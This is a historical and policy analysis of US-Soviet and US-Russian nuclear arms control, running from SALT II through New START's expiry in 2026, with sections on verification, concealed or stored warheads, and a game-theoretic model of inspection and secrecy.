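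On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on SALT, which he accused the Soviet Union of violating. Reagan (1986) added in *Letter to Congressional Leaders* that the agreements had "codified a very major arms buildup" and that Soviet warheads and bombs had quadrupled since 1972. Estimates by Norris and colleagues roughly support this growth, but they also show that the American total rose by more than half from a much higher starting point.

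The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a decision on two old Poseidon submarines kept the United States in "technical compliance" for a few more months. The United States had 550 land-based and 640 submarine-launched missiles with MIRVs, which left room for 130 bombers with cruise missiles under the limit of 1,320. It exceeded that limit on 28 November, when the 131st bomber landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas.

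The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called the deployment a "major mistake" that would make new agreements harder to reach. Reagan had predicted that the Soviet Union would not necessarily expand its forces much further without SALT II, because they already exceeded any reasonable military need. By the end of 1987, the Soviet Union had 2,515 launchers and bombers, nine more than a year earlier. The two governments signed START I in 1991.

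## How deep nuclear cuts were agreed and where the next cuts stopped

In December 1987, a year after the United States had exceeded the SALT II ceiling, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. In July 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START I, the first treaty reducing long-range weapons to take effect. The two governments carried out both treaties, so an explanation of why later talks stalled also has to be consistent with these successes.

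### Zero on both sides

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

Soviet generals mostly supported this unequal exchange, because the American missiles in Europe could hit Soviet targets very quickly. But many objected to including shorter-range missiles, especially the new Oka, which NATO called the SS-23. Moscow put the Oka's range at 400 kilometres, which would have left it outside the ban. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, insisted on including it, and the Soviet Union destroyed 239 Okas. Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that even disproportionate cuts were justified if they cleared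 Europe of nuclear weapons.

A limit of zero avoided most of the arguments that had slowed earlier talks, because the two sides had no ratio to negotiate and didn't have to decide how many missiles of one type were worth one of another. In April 1987 Shultz claimed a right to match the Soviet Union in shorter-range missiles, although the United States had none deployed. Gorbachev replied that neither side needed any.

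West Germany's Pershing missiles were a harder problem, because the Americans refused on principle to bargain over an ally's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl solved it in August by promising to eliminate the missiles once the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed theirs.

Gorbachev had also stopped making the treaty depend on other agreements. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he had offered cuts in medium-range and long-range missiles only as a package with limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for missile defences partly based in space. Reagan would not accept the limits, and the summit failed. In February 1987 the Politburo decided to "untie the package". Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued for this in a memorandum the day before, citing mainly American politics. He thought the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan so much that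 only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office.

### Why Moscow wanted START

Money was a strong motive for Gorbachev. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* quotes notes from a Politburo meeting a few days before the summit, where Gorbachev warned that a new stage of the arms race would be beyond Soviet strength because the existing race was already "at the limit of our possibilities". A Soviet background paper estimated that the country was four to five years behind the United States in research on space-based defences. Gorbachev rejected a cautious negotiating plan from senior military and diplomatic officials, preferring the advice of his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, who wanted to open by proposing a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons.

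The START talks began in 1982. According to Nikolai Sokov, the Soviet Union broke them off in November 1983, when American medium-range missiles began to arrive in Europe, and agreed to new talks in January 1985. Even after the INF Treaty, Moscow would not accept START unless Washington promised to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1989–1992, Volume XXXI, START I, 1989–1991* records that the Soviet side dropped this condition at a foreign ministers' meeting in Wyoming in September 1989.

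The United States had money troubles too. In February 1990 Senators John Warner and Sam Nunn told Bush that Congress would not keep paying for his new missiles, large numbers of B-2 bombers and SDI without a major breakthrough in arms control. A month later Bush proposed to Gorbachev that a second treaty eliminate all land-based missiles with MIRVs, which became the main idea of START II. By 1991 the Soviet economy was in steep decline, and Bush told his officials to finish START I before a summer summit, which they did with two days to spare.

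### How much of the cut was surplus

START I allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. A country with 10,000 warheads would have had to remove 40 per cent of them, or less if many were on bombers, whose warheads the treaty undercounted. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) credits START I with removing roughly 80 per cent of all strategic nuclear weapons then in existence, but that figure includes reductions from later agreements and from decisions each government made alone.

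Many of the Soviet weapons were near the end of their working lives. In 1991 the Soviet navy had 62 submarines with long-range missiles, 35 of them from an older generation. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Moscow research group, notes that those 35 would have reached the end of their service lives by 2001, the year of START I's final deadline. Podvig (1998), in *The Russian Strategic Forces*, counts 28 submarines left by the beginning of 1997 and adds that Russia had finished dismantling its three oldest types of land-based missile a year earlier.

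In October 1991 Gorbachev offered to go down to 5,000 warheads unilaterally. According to a CIA assessment, *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (The Black Vault), the Soviet Union had already deactivated some of the missiles he promised to take off alert.

Ageing equipment made the cuts easier to accept, but Moscow also gave up modern weapons in return for American reductions that it could not have obtained by letting its own forces decay. The Oka was new, and START I separately halved the number of SS-18s, the heavy ten-warhead missiles that had worried Senator Jackson's supporters, from 308 to 154. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy an improved version of the SS-18 only in 1988.

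The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I, leaving long-range weapons in four countries. Under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the treaty and agreed to give up their weapons. The treaty took effect in December 1994.

### START II and Russia's land-based missiles

In January 1992 Bush proposed a further cut, reportedly to 4,700 warheads, if both sides gave up MIRVs on land. According to NTI's *START II*, Russian President Boris Yeltsin answered the next day with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 and reportedly wanted to remove MIRVs from submarines too. The treaty they signed a year later set a limit of 3,000 to 3,500. It banned MIRVs on land but allowed each side up to 1,750 warheads on submarines.

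A good argument supported treating land-based and submarine-launched missiles differently. Suppose an attacker must fire two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If the silo holds a ten-warhead missile, the attacker uses two warheads to destroy ten, and the missile's owner may therefore feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. If the missile has only one warhead, the attacker uses two to destroy one and gains nothing by the exchange. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so putting several warheads on their missiles does not create the same incentive to strike first.

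But the ban would have affected the two countries unequally, as the treaty rules and Podvig's account of the Russian forces show. Russia kept most of its warheads on land, while the United States kept most of its missile warheads at sea.

| Land-based missile | Warheads on each | Number | What START II required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian SS-18 | 10 | 154 allowed by START I | Destroy all; 90 silos could take single-warhead missiles |
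| Russian SS-19 | 6 | About 160 in 1997 | Keep at most 105, with one warhead each |
| Russian SS-24 | 10 | 46 | Remove all |
| Russian SS-25 | 1 | 360 | No change |
| American Minuteman III | 3 | About 500 | Keep, with one warhead each |

The last column reflects the treaty's rules on "downloading", or removing warheads from a missile without destroying it. A country could generally remove no more than four warheads per missile, which was enough to make a three-warhead Minuteman permissible but not a ten-warhead SS-18. Negotiators made an exception for 105 SS-19s, which could lose five. The United States had to retire its own ten-warhead Peacekeeper, but it had only 50 of those.

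The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) reports Russian critics' argument that the United States could store the warheads it removed and put them back later, while Russia would have destroyed the missiles themselves. By one Russian calculation, the United States would have about 2,000 warheads available to put back. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach the treaty's limit, at a cost of $40–50 billion.

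The factory was building no more than ten missiles a year, and at that rate Rokhlin's programme would have taken 50 to 70 years. Even at the factory's full capacity of 40 to 50 missiles a year, it would have taken at least ten years.

Yeltsin's ministers replied that Russia's forces would shrink whatever the Duma did, so the Duma should use the treaty to bring American forces down too. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, said the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads without START II. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians and Their Nukes* reported that half of Russia's intercontinental missiles had already passed their planned service lives. Podvig was less worried about the missiles' age. In April 1997 Russia had successfully launched an SS-18 that had been in service for more than 20 years, and he thought that extending service lives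 would let Russia keep about 4,000 warheads without great effort, provided it did not have to destroy its MIRV missiles.

These estimates are rough and came from different people, but together they explain the Duma's reluctance. Without START II, Russia might have had 4,000 warheads to America's 8,000, or half as many. With the treaty, Russian critics expected Russia to have about 1,500 by 2010 to America's 3,500, or 43 per cent as many. The treaty would have narrowed the gap in warheads but left Russia slightly further behind in proportion. Russia could reach parity only if a further treaty brought the Americans down to about 1,500 as well.

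### From the Duma to the end of the ABM Treaty

The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. Yeltsin had sent it to the Duma in 1995, but the deputies did not vote on it for five years. The two governments addressed one Russian objection by moving the final deadline to the end of 2007, by which time most of the missiles would be due for retirement anyway.

Other disputes repeatedly delayed the Duma's work on START II. In the spring of 1998 Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by refusing to take up his other priorities. Fewer than 50 deputies attended a briefing on the treaty that June, though its organisers had expected more than 150. The Duma put off a debate in December 1998 after American and British air strikes on Iraq. It cancelled another, planned for 2 April 1999, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. Deputies also complained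 about NATO's expansion into central and eastern Europe.

Podvig thought the opposition was largely political and had little to do with the treaty's real defects. The delays partly support his view, but even advocates of ratification agreed that START II favoured the United States. A more balanced treaty might have survived a few bad months in US-Russian relations.

The strongest objection concerned missile defence. Washington wanted a national system against small attacks from countries such as North Korea, and in January 1999 it announced that it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty. Russian deputies doubted that the system would stay small. Missiles with MIRVs were the cheapest way to overwhelm it, and START II would have eliminated Russia's land-based ones. Yuri Maslyukov, a former Communist deputy, warned that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010, a force small enough for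 even a limited defence to threaten.

Vladimir Putin, the new president, had a more cooperative Duma after the elections of December 1999. It approved START II on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, but with conditions. The treaty could not take effect until the United States had ratified several 1997 agreements on the scope of the ABM Treaty, and an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would give Russia grounds to leave START II. The United States had linked the ABM Treaty to offensive limits in 1972, but American officials denied that the link existed when Russia made offensive limits depend on the ABM Treaty.

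The Senate never approved the 1997 agreements. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. By then the treaty had gone nine years without taking effect. The American withdrawal ended any chance that it would, but the treaty's ban on land-based MIRVs was much of the reason it had already stalled.

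### START III had to wait for START II

Clinton and Yeltsin had planned a remedy, START III, in Helsinki in March 1997. Its limit of 2,000–2,500 warheads would have spared Russia from building hundreds of missiles to keep up. It would also have been the first of these treaties to require the destruction of warheads, addressing Russia's complaint about American stocks. The two presidents agreed to discuss tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range ones for use on or near a battlefield) and sea-launched cruise missiles separately.

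Negotiations on START III could begin only after START II took effect, however. The American administration did not intend to discuss the elements of START III in detail before Russia ratified START II, according to a US policy statement on the Acronym Institute's website. Many Russian deputies wanted START III because it would fix START II, and some wanted to skip straight to it. They feared that if they ratified START II first, the Americans would have what they wanted and no reason to go further.

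Officials held preliminary talks and exchanged draft texts in 2000. Russia then proposed a limit of 1,000 to 1,500 warheads, close to the number it expected to afford, provided the ABM Treaty survived. The United States did not accept the lower number. At Geneva in 1927, the country with the greatest needs had kept the common ceiling high. This time Russia, the poorer country, wanted a low ceiling, and the richer United States had no pressing reason to agree.

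### SORT: lower numbers, few rules

Bush and Putin signed SORT on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. Its limit of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads was well below START II's, but it was easier to agree on because it left out the most disputed rules. It did not ban land-based MIRVs, so Russia could keep its heavy missiles, and it did not require either side to destroy warheads, so the United States could store the ones it removed. It also did not limit missile defences.

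SORT's reduction was also smaller than it looks. Bush's officials applied the limit to "operationally deployed" warheads. The Arms Control Association's *The START III Framework at a Glance* explains that this left out warheads on bombers and submarines undergoing refits. The older START rules would have counted them, so the association considers SORT's ceiling similar to the one planned for START III.

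New START replaced SORT before the 2012 deadline, so SORT's limit never became binding. Both countries reduced their forces anyway. SORT recorded plans they already had, so it is weak evidence that a treaty can make governments do something they would otherwise avoid.

### New START and its bombers

START I and its inspections were due to end in December 2009. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitri Medvedev signed New START in Prague the following April. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and brought back detailed counting rules and inspections. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) explains that this cap was meant to prevent breakout, in which a country with many spare launchers quickly expands its deployed force.

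The parties had until February 2018 to comply (Pifer, *Nuclear Arms Control in 2013*, 2013). They were already close to complying on 1 March 2013, according to official figures in *Russia and President Obama's disarmament initiative* (2013), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW.

| 1 March 2013 | United States | Russia | Ceiling for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,654 | 1,480 | 1,550 |
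| Deployed missiles and bombers | 792 | 492 | 700 |
| Launchers and bombers in all | 1,028 | 900 | 800 |

Russia was already below both ceilings on deployed forces five years before the deadline, and could have added 208 missiles and bombers. Brookings' *Obama Renews Arms Control Push* observes that Russia would need to build new missiles just to maintain forces at the limits, while the United States could do so with its existing forces. Russia also depended on putting more warheads on each missile, and averaged three per deployed missile or bomber, compared with about two for the United States. New START did not revive the ban on land-based MIRVs, and Russia's new Yars missile carried at least three warheads, much as opponents of START II had recommended in the 1990s.

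New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so the official total understated how many weapons were available. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 bombs and cruise missiles for its bombers. If the country assigned 60 bombers to nuclear missions, they would count as 60 of the 1,550 warheads allowed, leaving 1,490 for missiles. Adding the 800 bomber weapons to those 1,490 gives a total of up to 2,290, almost 50% more than the official limit.

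One argument for the rule is that American bombers have not stood ready with nuclear weapons aboard since 1992, so a count of what they carry from day to day would be zero. But hundreds of weapons are stored at the bomber bases, and crews could load them within days or weeks. A country that wanted more nuclear weapons under the same ceiling could therefore move them from missiles to bombers.

### The American offer of 2013

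In Berlin on 19 June 2013, Obama said that the United States could safely reduce its deployed long-range weapons "by up to one-third" and that he would seek negotiated cuts with Russia (White House, *President Obama Speaks to the People of Berlin*, 2013). Morley and Kimball calculate that this would leave each side with about 1,000 to 1,100 warheads (*Obama Calls for Deeper Nuclear Cuts*, 2013).

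At home, twenty-four Republican senators insisted that Obama make any further cuts by treaty, which would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama seeks further cuts to U.S., Russia nuclear arsenals* (2013) reported that he had left open an informal arrangement in which the two sides would make cuts in step. Because of Russia's response, he never had to choose between a treaty and an informal arrangement.

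Russia's first objection was to missile defence. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the two sides could not discuss cuts until they found an acceptable solution on defences, and Moscow had been asking for a legal guarantee that American interceptors would not be aimed at its missiles. Brookings' *Moscow Should Stop Stonewalling on Arms Cuts* (2013) argues that by 2017 the United States would have at most 44 interceptors able to stop a long-range warhead, against the 1,550 warheads that Russia could deploy. In March 2013 the Pentagon had also cancelled the part of its European missile defence plan that worried Russia most.

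Russian planners had reason to compare the American interceptors with the Russian warheads that would survive an American first strike. If only one in ten survived, Russia would have 155 left under New START and 100 under Obama's proposal. Forty-four interceptors that never missed could stop 28 per cent of the 155 and 44 per cent of the 100. Real interceptors are far from perfect, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites Russian experts who thought no existing or planned American system could significantly affect their deterrent. The objection was weak in 2013, but it grows stronger as the number of warheads falls or the number of interceptors rises, and no treaty had limited the interceptors since 2002.

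Russia's second concern was precise conventional weapons. The Associated Press' *Russia* (2013) reports that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wanted talks to cover "prompt global strike", an American plan for non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets quickly. Moscow feared that such weapons could destroy its silos and bases without a nuclear attack. A country with 492 deployed missiles and bombers has fewer targets to protect than one with 792, but it can also safely lose fewer of them. New START did not stop the United States from developing such weapons.

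Lavrov also said that any cuts below New START would have to involve every country with nuclear weapons, because Russia and the United States would be approaching the levels of the others. Brookings puts the French arsenal at about 300 weapons and the Chinese and British arsenals at about 250 each, while Russia and the United States had about 4,500 each, including stored and tactical weapons. On those figures, Lavrov's claim was premature. But Britain and France were American allies, and Russia did not want its own total to fall while their weapons added to the American side of the balance. OSW adds that Russia was also concerned about status, because large arsenals still set it and the United States apart from other nuclear powers. That month Putin questioned even the INF Treaty, arguing that other countries were now developing the missiles it denied to Russia.

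OSW concludes that Russia did not want further reductions and hoped to use talks about them to obtain limits on American defences. This fits Russia's position in 2000, when it proposed a limit of 1,000 to 1,500 warheads on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. That range includes Obama's figure, and lower limits would still have saved Russia money in 2013, but Obama was not offering to replace the treaty.

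## Why cheating matters more as permitted numbers fall

Russia's case against American interceptors grew stronger as the number of warheads fell, and cheating also matters more at lower numbers. Suppose both sides accept a ceiling of *L* warheads and one secretly keeps *h* more. Its proportional advantage is *h/L*, which, for a given *h*, grows as *L* falls.

| Ceiling | Advantage from 100 hidden warheads | Hidden warheads needed for a 10% advantage |
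|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (START I) | 1.7% | 600 |
| 1,550 (New START) | 6.5% | 155 |
| 300 | 33% | 30 |

The last column shows how small a violation monitors must be able to detect. A government that can tolerate a rival's secret advantage of a tenth must be able to detect 600 extra warheads under the highest of these ceilings but as few as 30 under the lowest, and 30 are much easier to hide. At a ceiling of zero, a single hidden weapon gives its owner a monopoly. Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that holding a country to a hundred nuclear weapons therefore takes less monitoring than holding it to none.

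### When the ratio misleads

Extra warheads help a country only if they change what it can do. Suppose two countries are limited to 300 warheads each, and one secretly keeps another 100. The other country has 200 warheads in single-warhead silos and 100 on submarines at sea. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, the cheat would have to use all 400 of its warheads to destroy the silos, and the other country would still have 100 to retaliate with.

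If the victim instead kept all 300 of its warheads in 150 silos, two to a silo, an attacker that kept to the limit would use up its whole force destroying them. A cheat would have 100 warheads left, and the victim would have none. The ratio of hidden to permitted warheads is a third in both cases, but the hidden stock is close to useless in the first and could be decisive in the second.

Large violations have also sometimes had small military effects. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements made between the world wars, found that even the most frequently violated ones did not suddenly upset the balance of power. Germany evaded the limits in the Treaty of Versailles throughout the 1920s, yet as late as 1930 this had hardly affected the security of its former enemies, who were much stronger, though it had affected their trust.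 French intelligence consistently overestimated the violations, which made France less willing to revise the treaty.

### Checking warships

Under the naval treaties, no inspectors visited shipyards. Governments declared the tonnage and dimensions of their new capital ships, and rivals checked on them through the press, spies and naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies. Coe and Vaynman explain that this was enough for battleships because they took years to build and usually stood in the open. In 1932 the Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. It was less sure about weight, because it expected observers to notice a large excess but thought they might miss a small one.

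At least two navies exceeded the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, estimates that the Japanese cruiser *Nachi* had a standard displacement of about 11,250 tons, and says the Naval General Staff knew that its additions, including extra accommodation, would take the ship over the limit. Wikipedia's *Zara-class cruiser* lists Italy's four ships of that class at 11,326 to 11,712 tons, which is 13 to 17 per cent over. These are secondary sources, but the excesses are too large to be rounding errors.

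*Nachi* had three sister ships. If all four were 1,250 tons overweight, Japan would have had 5,000 undeclared tons, an advantage equal to 4.6 per cent of its 1930 heavy-cruiser ceiling of 108,400 tons. The excess would have equalled half a cruiser, but nobody could count it because it was spread across four hulls.

*Mogami Class* (1942), by the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence, offers more dramatic but weaker evidence. It lists the Japanese cruisers' official displacement as 8,500 tons and their estimated displacement as 14,000. By then Japan had left the treaties and rearmed the ships with 8-inch guns, and the American estimate may not have measured standard displacement. The figures therefore cannot show how far the ships exceeded their declared weight when they were new.

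The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study concluded that the signatories had apparently honoured the naval treaties. That seems right for the number of ships, but some ships seem to have exceeded their weight limits. The study also reports that American officers came to believe Japan was fortifying the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, in breach of the 1922 freeze. No naval observers could visit to check, and officers who had once scorned inspection began to want it. The study found nothing in Japanese records to support the charge, but the belief had already helped persuade Americans that Japan would not keep its promises.

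### From satellites to inspectors

Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that under SALT I, SALT II and the ABM Treaty, each side relied on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. Coe and Vaynman think satellites made SALT I possible after an attempted freeze failed in 1964, when neither side could yet watch the other's missiles well enough.

Satellites could count silos but could easily lose track of the mobile missiles covered by the INF talks. In the first round of those talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. The negotiators eventually agreed on narrower access. They also found a way to monitor a missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted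 ones.

START I used satellites, data exchanges and on-site visits to verify compliance. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critical assessment of the later treaty, counts twelve types of inspection and exhibition under START I. For warheads, inspectors reported only whether a missile's front section held more than the number assigned to its type.

Even this yes-or-no question caused trouble, because the hosts covered the warheads to protect their designs. According to U.S. Department of Defense records, the United States held a demonstration at its submarine base in Kings Bay, Georgia, in February 2005 to resolve concerns about Trident II missiles, and agreed to add a measuring device to the inspections. A year later Russia demonstrated the cover on its SS-25. Under another Department of Defense text, later measurements of that cover could differ by at most 5 per cent from those taken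 at the demonstration.

### Checking one missile under New START

Under New START, inspectors had the harder task of checking whether an individual missile carried the number of warheads declared for it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, each side also put a unique identifier on every missile and bomber, and notified the other when it moved one.

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out much of the inspection procedure. Within four hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, their leader names the site they want to see. The hosts restrict movement there so that they cannot secretly remove a missile. They state how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carries. The inspectors then choose one missile and read its identifier, which links it to the exchanged data.

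The hosts then remove the missile's front section, or bring out the whole missile, and show the inspectors the covered warheads. Under draft treaty language in a leaked American telegram from 2009, *cable 09STATE95978*, the hosts could cover each warhead separately or put a hard cover over the whole front section, with a raised "tower" for each warhead. No cover for a single warhead, and no tower, could be large enough to hide two. Rigid American ones had to be less than 70 centimetres wide at the base. Inspectors could therefore count the warheads without seeing what they looked like.

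Random checks of this kind remain useful as forces shrink. If a fraction *f* of a country's missiles carry more warheads than declared, and inspectors check *n* missiles at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With ten checks a year, a country that overloads a tenth of its missiles has about a 65 per cent chance of being caught that year, whether it has 500 missiles or 100. But this works only for missiles at declared sites. A country could hide warheads elsewhere, and a lower ceiling does not reduce the number of possible hiding places.

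New START allowed 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 under START I, and the Heritage Foundation complained that few of START I's verification provisions had survived intact. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that each of the ten inspections at bases for deployed weapons covered what had taken two inspections under START I, so together with the eight inspections of non-deployed weapons they were equivalent to 28. Inspectors also had only 35 sites to cover, all in Russia, compared with 70 in four former Soviet republics under START I.

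Edward Warner, who represented the American defence secretary in the New START negotiations, told the Senate in 2010 that short-notice inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other had a good chance of finding a discrepancy, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. Inspections stopped in 2020, and American analysts had to assess Russia's compliance without them. The Federation of American Scientists cites their assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. An excess of 30 would have been about 2 per cent of the limit.

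### Legal warheads in storage

A country need not hide warheads to prepare for breakout. It can store them legally and later put them back on its missiles, which is called uploading. The Federation of American Scientists made these estimates of how many each side could add in 2026:

| Extra warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically; 800–900 at most | 200–300 |
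| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

The United States could add 800 to 900 warheads and Russia 600 to 700, excluding bombers and using the realistic figure for submarines. These additions equal 52 to 58 per cent of the 1,550 ceiling for the United States and 39 to 45 per cent for Russia. A secret stock of 100 warheads would be small by comparison.

How quickly a country could load extra warheads matters, as well as how many it could load. Bombers are the quickest to load, but weapons kept aboard them are more vulnerable to accidents and terrorist attack. Uploading the American submarine force would take many months, because each submarine has to return to port. Commanders also have a reason to leave space on the missiles, since a fully loaded submarine cannot fire a missile with only a few warheads. Uploading land-based missiles would also take a lot of time and labour.

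*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began a race to load more warheads onto existing missiles. The American total in the table is larger, so her warning depends on Russia being able to add warheads faster.

Lower ceilings make this problem worse if governments meet them by storing warheads. A country whose missiles can hold 2,400 warheads can add 850 under a ceiling of 1,550, an increase of 55 per cent. If the ceiling falls to 1,000 and the missiles stay the same, it can add 1,400, an increase of 140 per cent. The cut lowers *L* and increases the reserve by the same amount. To avoid this, a treaty has to make the parties destroy missiles, as START II would have done, or warheads, as Clinton and Yeltsin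 planned for START III.

### When openness is dangerous

Closer inspection might reveal hidden warheads, but it can also expose other secrets. Coe and Vaynman model this tradeoff. One state, B, might arm in secret. The other, A, tries to detect this and can respond with an arms race, sanctions or war. All of these are costly, so both states could gain from a deal in which A offers concessions in exchange for B staying unarmed.

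B will keep its side only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the condition is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which A can use to reward B and can withdraw. *G* is what B gains by becoming newly armed instead of being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

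As an invented example, let *S* be 10, *λ* be 0.2 and *k* be 1. If *G* is 30, the temptation is 5, and A needs at least a 38 per cent chance of detection. If a lower ceiling makes the same secret weapons more valuable and raises *G* to 45, the temptation rises to 8 and the required chance to 75 per cent.

If A's own spies and satellites are good enough, B can agree to a limit without letting anyone in. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, who may learn where its forces are weak. A might then do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the deal, and it cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned. B will therefore refuse access beyond some safe level. If that level gives A a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second.

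Without this danger, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because B could show A everything. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

Their most vivid case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear inspections even with no weapons to find.

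Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers worried that France would see the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The Americans did not want Japanese inspectors to learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the spending better inspection arrangements would have prevented.

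The minimum level of detection is also harder to determine in practice than in the model. In *Proving the Negative*, which applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to monitoring AI training, Daley (2026) gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

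The 1927 Geneva conference fits the model poorly. Cruisers were large, slow to build and fairly easy to count, so the model implies that the three powers should have been able to limit them without inspectors. They failed because they could not agree on tonnage, guns and parity. In 1930 they did limit cruisers, with no better means of checking. The model cannot explain the difference because it assumes that a deal will follow whenever one would leave both sides better off, however they divide the gains, and at Geneva the powers disagreed only about that division. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge in a note that political changes in Germany and Japan, not a failure of monitoring, ended the naval treaties.

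Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to a New Books Network summary, she argues in her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. This argument fits the cruiser talks better, since Britain, the United States and Japan all changed governments between the Geneva and London conferences.

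## New START's lapse and the problem of a third nuclear power

New START inspections stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. The treaty lasted almost six more years, and the available evidence suggests that both sides stayed at or near its limits until the end. It lapsed because the two governments had nothing ready to replace it.

### From suspension to expiry

In 2020 Donald Trump's first administration tried to bring China into nuclear talks and failed. It then offered Russia a short extension of New START in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Moscow rejected the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Joe Biden took office about two weeks before the treaty was due to expire and agreed with Putin to extend it for the full five years, the only extension the treaty allowed.

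American and Russian officials met three times under Biden to discuss strategic stability. Washington ended those talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks would have to include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States then stopped sending its own. Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, reported that Russia had also stopped giving notice of missile tests.

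That June, Biden's officials offered unconditional talks on a future framework (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). Russia would not separate arms control from the rest of its relationship with the United States. Ryabkov, still deputy foreign minister, complained that the Americans picked the issues that interested them and dropped those that mattered to Russia.

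The State Department judged Russia's suspension a breach of the treaty. It found a possible small excess over the limits in 2024, but no large-scale activity above them.

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was being "grossly violated" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). The charge of violation is fair if it refers to inspections and data, but the State Department's findings do not support it for the number of warheads.

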